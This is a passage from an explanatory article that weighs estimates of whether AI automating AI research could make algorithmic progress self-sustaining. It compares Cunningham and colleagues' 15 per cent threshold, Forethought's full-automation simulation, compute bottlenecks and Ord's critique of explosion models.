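| 0 | 4.1 years | 6.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 14-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.3 years | 41-fold |
| 1 | 0.6 years | 243-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.3 years | 2,900-fold |

When s is 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. A forecast that holds staff and chips constant therefore depends heavily on s, and small errors matter most when s·r is close to 1.

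### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues split s into two parts, because better algorithms add to research effort by making AI more capable. Their condition for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute is

r × (rise in research input from 1 per cent more capability) × (rise in capability from 1 per cent more efficiency) > 1

They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration" and distinguish it from full automation. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Under this condition, such a machine would not cause one if the difficulty of finding ideas rose quickly enough.

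To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They also take r to be 1, so research input has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research input, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

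They then estimate how much each point has added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, the document that describes the model's testing. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

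That is below the threshold but would still be a large effect. It corresponds to an s of 0.56. If s stayed at that level and r is 1, long-run growth in efficiency would be 2.3 times what staff and compute alone could sustain.

### Testing the 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Staff productivity is also only one part of research input. If labour and experimental compute count equally, making staff four times as productive only doubles it.

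Anthropic's code output suggests the opposite. The lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The table spreads each of these gains over the same 16 points.

| Measure of AI's help | Gain per ECI point | s |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, 1.4- to 2-fold | 2 to 4 per cent | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain for staff, who count for half of research input | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
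| Fourfold gain in research input | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| Eightfold rise in merged code | 13 per cent | 0.84 |

Even the eightfold figure falls short of 15 per cent, and lines of code are a generous measure of research.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI's help doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain would have risen from 6 per cent per point to 17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

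The calculation also combines two models, since staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. This probably matters less, because a fourfold gain would reach the threshold only if Mythos Preview scored no more than nine points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The threshold depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would be about 7 per cent, which the fourfold gain would pass. But such fast progress is hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the calibration. A tenfold gain in efficiency should add 15 points to the ECI, and a fivefold increase in training compute another 10. Claude gained only 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year later. A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is consistent with that increase only if Anthropic's training compute hardly grew.

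Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain per ECI point, which doesn't rely on what staff say about their own productivity. It treats a more capable AI researcher as worth some number of less capable ones. Estimates based on a 2023 study imply that a one-point increase is worth as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research input.

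At the top of that range, a laboratory would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold, while at the bottom even the whole budget would not be enough. No laboratory publishes the share it spends this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Even 9 per cent therefore looks high, because it would require a share of 29 to 58 per cent. The evidence is old, though, and combines results for different tasks and generations of models.

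In a later note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Most of these checks suggest that AI had not reached the threshold by the time of Opus 4.8, but none of them shows how fast AI is approaching it.

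### A simulation of full automation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, start their simulation later, when AI has just become able to do all AI research. They replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute then stays constant, while the supply of AI labour rises in proportion to software quality.

Forethought's r already includes the weight of AI labour in research, so it corresponds to s·r in the notation used here. Its median of 1.2 therefore can't be compared directly with the r of about 1 for AI laboratories. The median comes from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, which give a λ/β of 2.4, multiplied by a weight of one half on labour.

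Davidson and Houlden start with Erdil and colleagues' historical estimate for computer vision and adjust it in five steps, shown in the table.

| Reason for the adjustment | Value of s·r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Later stages of training bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
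| Researchers no longer get to work at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the historical one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The third adjustment, which accounts for holding compute flat, is especially important. If labour and compute count equally, as Forethought assumes elsewhere, and both used to grow at the same rate, this adjustment should halve the value from 4 to 2. Davidson and Houlden cut it only to 3, arguing that rising compute never gave researchers more experiments at the scale of the largest models, because those models kept growing too. If the value were cut to 2, the later adjustments would bring it to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

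The simulation also requires an estimate of how much faster research becomes on the first day of full automation. Surveys of researchers imply that software progress would be 10 to 28 times as fast. A simple formula gives 15, far less than the 900-fold rise in labour, because researchers duplicate work and share a fixed amount of compute. Forethought uses a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

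Finally, the simulation assumes that software has a limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level at full automation. Part of this range comes from guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. As software approaches the limit, s·r falls steadily to zero.

With every parameter at its median, software at first doubles every 11 days instead of every three months. Progress then speeds up by only about a sixth over the next 12 weeks before it starts to slow. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year instead of four, so most of the extra progress comes from the initial jump in speed.

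Forethought ran the simulation many times with parameters drawn at random from their ranges. In 57 per cent of runs, software alone brought at least three years of AI progress at the recent overall pace within one year, and in 18 per cent it brought at least ten years. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

The simulation shows that a laboratory with flat compute could progress much faster than today's pace for a year or more, even if s·r is below 1. But the laboratory would have to start from full automation, and the estimated size of the initial jump is based mainly on surveys.

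### Models that include the wider economy

The GATE simulation's default r of 1.25 would be high enough for growth to speed up if research input rose in proportion to A. If half of research input came from compute, and compute stayed flat, s·r would be only 0.63. However, GATE doesn't hold compute flat, because investment in its simulated economy responds to what AI can earn.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a more general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which Cunningham and colleagues build on. They assume that AI can do research as well as people, so the supply of research labour is compute multiplied by its efficiency. In their model, progress in one field can also help another, and economic growth can pay for more compute.

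Their theory shows that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. Suppose doubling efficiency in one field multiplies its flow of new ideas by 2^0.7. That is less than double, so progress in the field would slow down without help from other fields. Now suppose there are two such fields, and doubling efficiency in either one also multiplies the other's flow by 2^0.4. When efficiency doubles in both, each field's flow is multiplied by 2^1.1, which is more than double, so progress in both speeds up.

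Cunningham and colleagues apply this to the efficiency of training AI and of running it. Cheaper running costs let a company use more AI researchers, who can then improve training. But the evidence so far suggests this link is weak. When METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, they found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run.

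Better AI can earn the money for more chips, so the loop through the economy matters for the question of flat compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through research. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still pay for most of the companies' spending.

In all three models, the evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find comes from a period when people did the research. The models have to rely on assumptions about how well AI labour can replace people and how far it can make up for a shortage of compute.

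### If experiments need compute

AI researchers can think of ideas and write code, but they need compute to test their ideas. How much this holds them back depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ (sigma). This is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs increases its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers.

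The next table shows how research input changes when AI labour rises and experimental compute stays fixed. Labour and compute count equally at the start.

| Increase in labour | Research input if σ = 2 | Research input if σ = 1 | Research input if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 900-fold | 240-fold | 30-fold | 1.998-fold |

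If σ is 0.5, research input can at most double, however many AI researchers the company runs. Once it has nearly doubled, s is close to zero, and the company is back on the path for flat input. If r is 1, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would eventually make efficiency only twice as high as it would otherwise have been.

Forethought assumes that σ is 1, and the calculations above that give labour and compute fixed weights rest on the same assumption. Under it, research input can grow without limit while compute stays flat.

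Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using staff numbers at leading companies and changes in the price of compute relative to researchers. Labour and compute looked like substitutes in their first estimate, but like strong complements once they allowed for the need to run experiments close to the scale of the largest models.

The same data can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using four times as much compute per researcher. If experiments at any scale are useful, σ is 2. But suppose only experiments at the scale of the largest models are useful, and those models need four times as much compute as before. Each researcher can then run the same number of useful experiments as before, although each one costs twice as much relative to the researcher's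 pay. Companies have not cut back in response to the higher price, so σ is 0.

Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of the largest models. More years of similar data would not settle this if both kept growing together. They suggest that laboratories could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, but AI labour could replace some of the people.

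A slowdown in training compute would partly ease the problem. If the largest models stopped growing, the compute needed for each experiment at their scale would stop growing too, and a fixed stock of chips could run the same number of these experiments every year. But if σ is low, that fixed number would still limit research.

AI may also be good at only some parts of research. Suppose a training run has two stages that need equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI cut the compute for that stage to zero, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", in which efficiency doubles faster for a while, then its growth slows as the other stage takes up a growing share of the compute. AI may help most where results are easy to check, such as making chips run an existing program faster, and less in designing new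 kinds of model.

A similar limit may apply to what AI can do outside research. AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at work whose results are hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency, which is measured on easily checked tasks, would then double faster, but broader measures of ability might not improve any faster.

### How an acceleration could end

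In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) objects to the form of these models. In Jones's equation, each doubling of A makes the next proportional gain harder by the same factor. These diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, and when s·r is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord attributes this to the equation's simple form. Other equations that look similar over the range researchers have observed can level off completely.

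He concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. An s·r above 1 today would be some evidence for an explosion, but progress could still fade after a few doublings. An s·r below 1 could also rise. The future of an acceleration is therefore uncertain even if the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is exactly right.

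Ord also points out that improvements come in steps. An AI system has to design its successor, and the company usually has to train the successor before it can help with research. He calls the time this takes the "generation time". In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described machines that double the speed of computers, which halves the time until the next doubling, so that speed becomes infinite within a few years.

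Such growth requires generations to become shorter without limit. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because training runs, experiments and chip manufacturing each take some minimum time. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency and the generation time falls from a year to six months and then to three, but can never fall below one month. The doubling time then settles at one month, and growth is exponential again, but much faster, until the technology approaches its limits.

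Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which some improvements go towards shortening training runs instead of making AI more capable. The results changed by no more than two percentage points. But this version still assumes that training runs can become arbitrarily short, so it doesn't test the effect of a minimum time per generation. With software doubling every 11 days in the median case, even a minimum of a few months would matter, unless each new generation brought many doublings at once.

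### AI's measured share of research

Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is evidence of progress in judgement as well as coding. But a higher success rate on single decisions doesn't show how much faster a whole project goes.

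AI's abilities are also uneven. According to the laboratories' system cards, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they seldom succeed at complex debugging. If a project needs both, people still have to do part of the work, and their time can become the bottleneck.

The calibration predates METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Cotra guesses that AI now makes the company's researchers ten times as productive. If so, research input has risen 3.2-fold, with labour and compute weighted equally.

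Claude's ECI score rose 16 points in at most 19 months, or at least 10 points a year. If all of the 3.2-fold rise in research input came in the year or so after October 2025, it was about 12 per cent per point, closer to the threshold than the earlier 9 per cent. It would reach 15 per cent if Anthropic's models had gained only seven and a half points in that time, or if AI had raised research input 4.7-fold. Cotra's tenfold figure is itself a guess, so the threshold is well within the margin of error.
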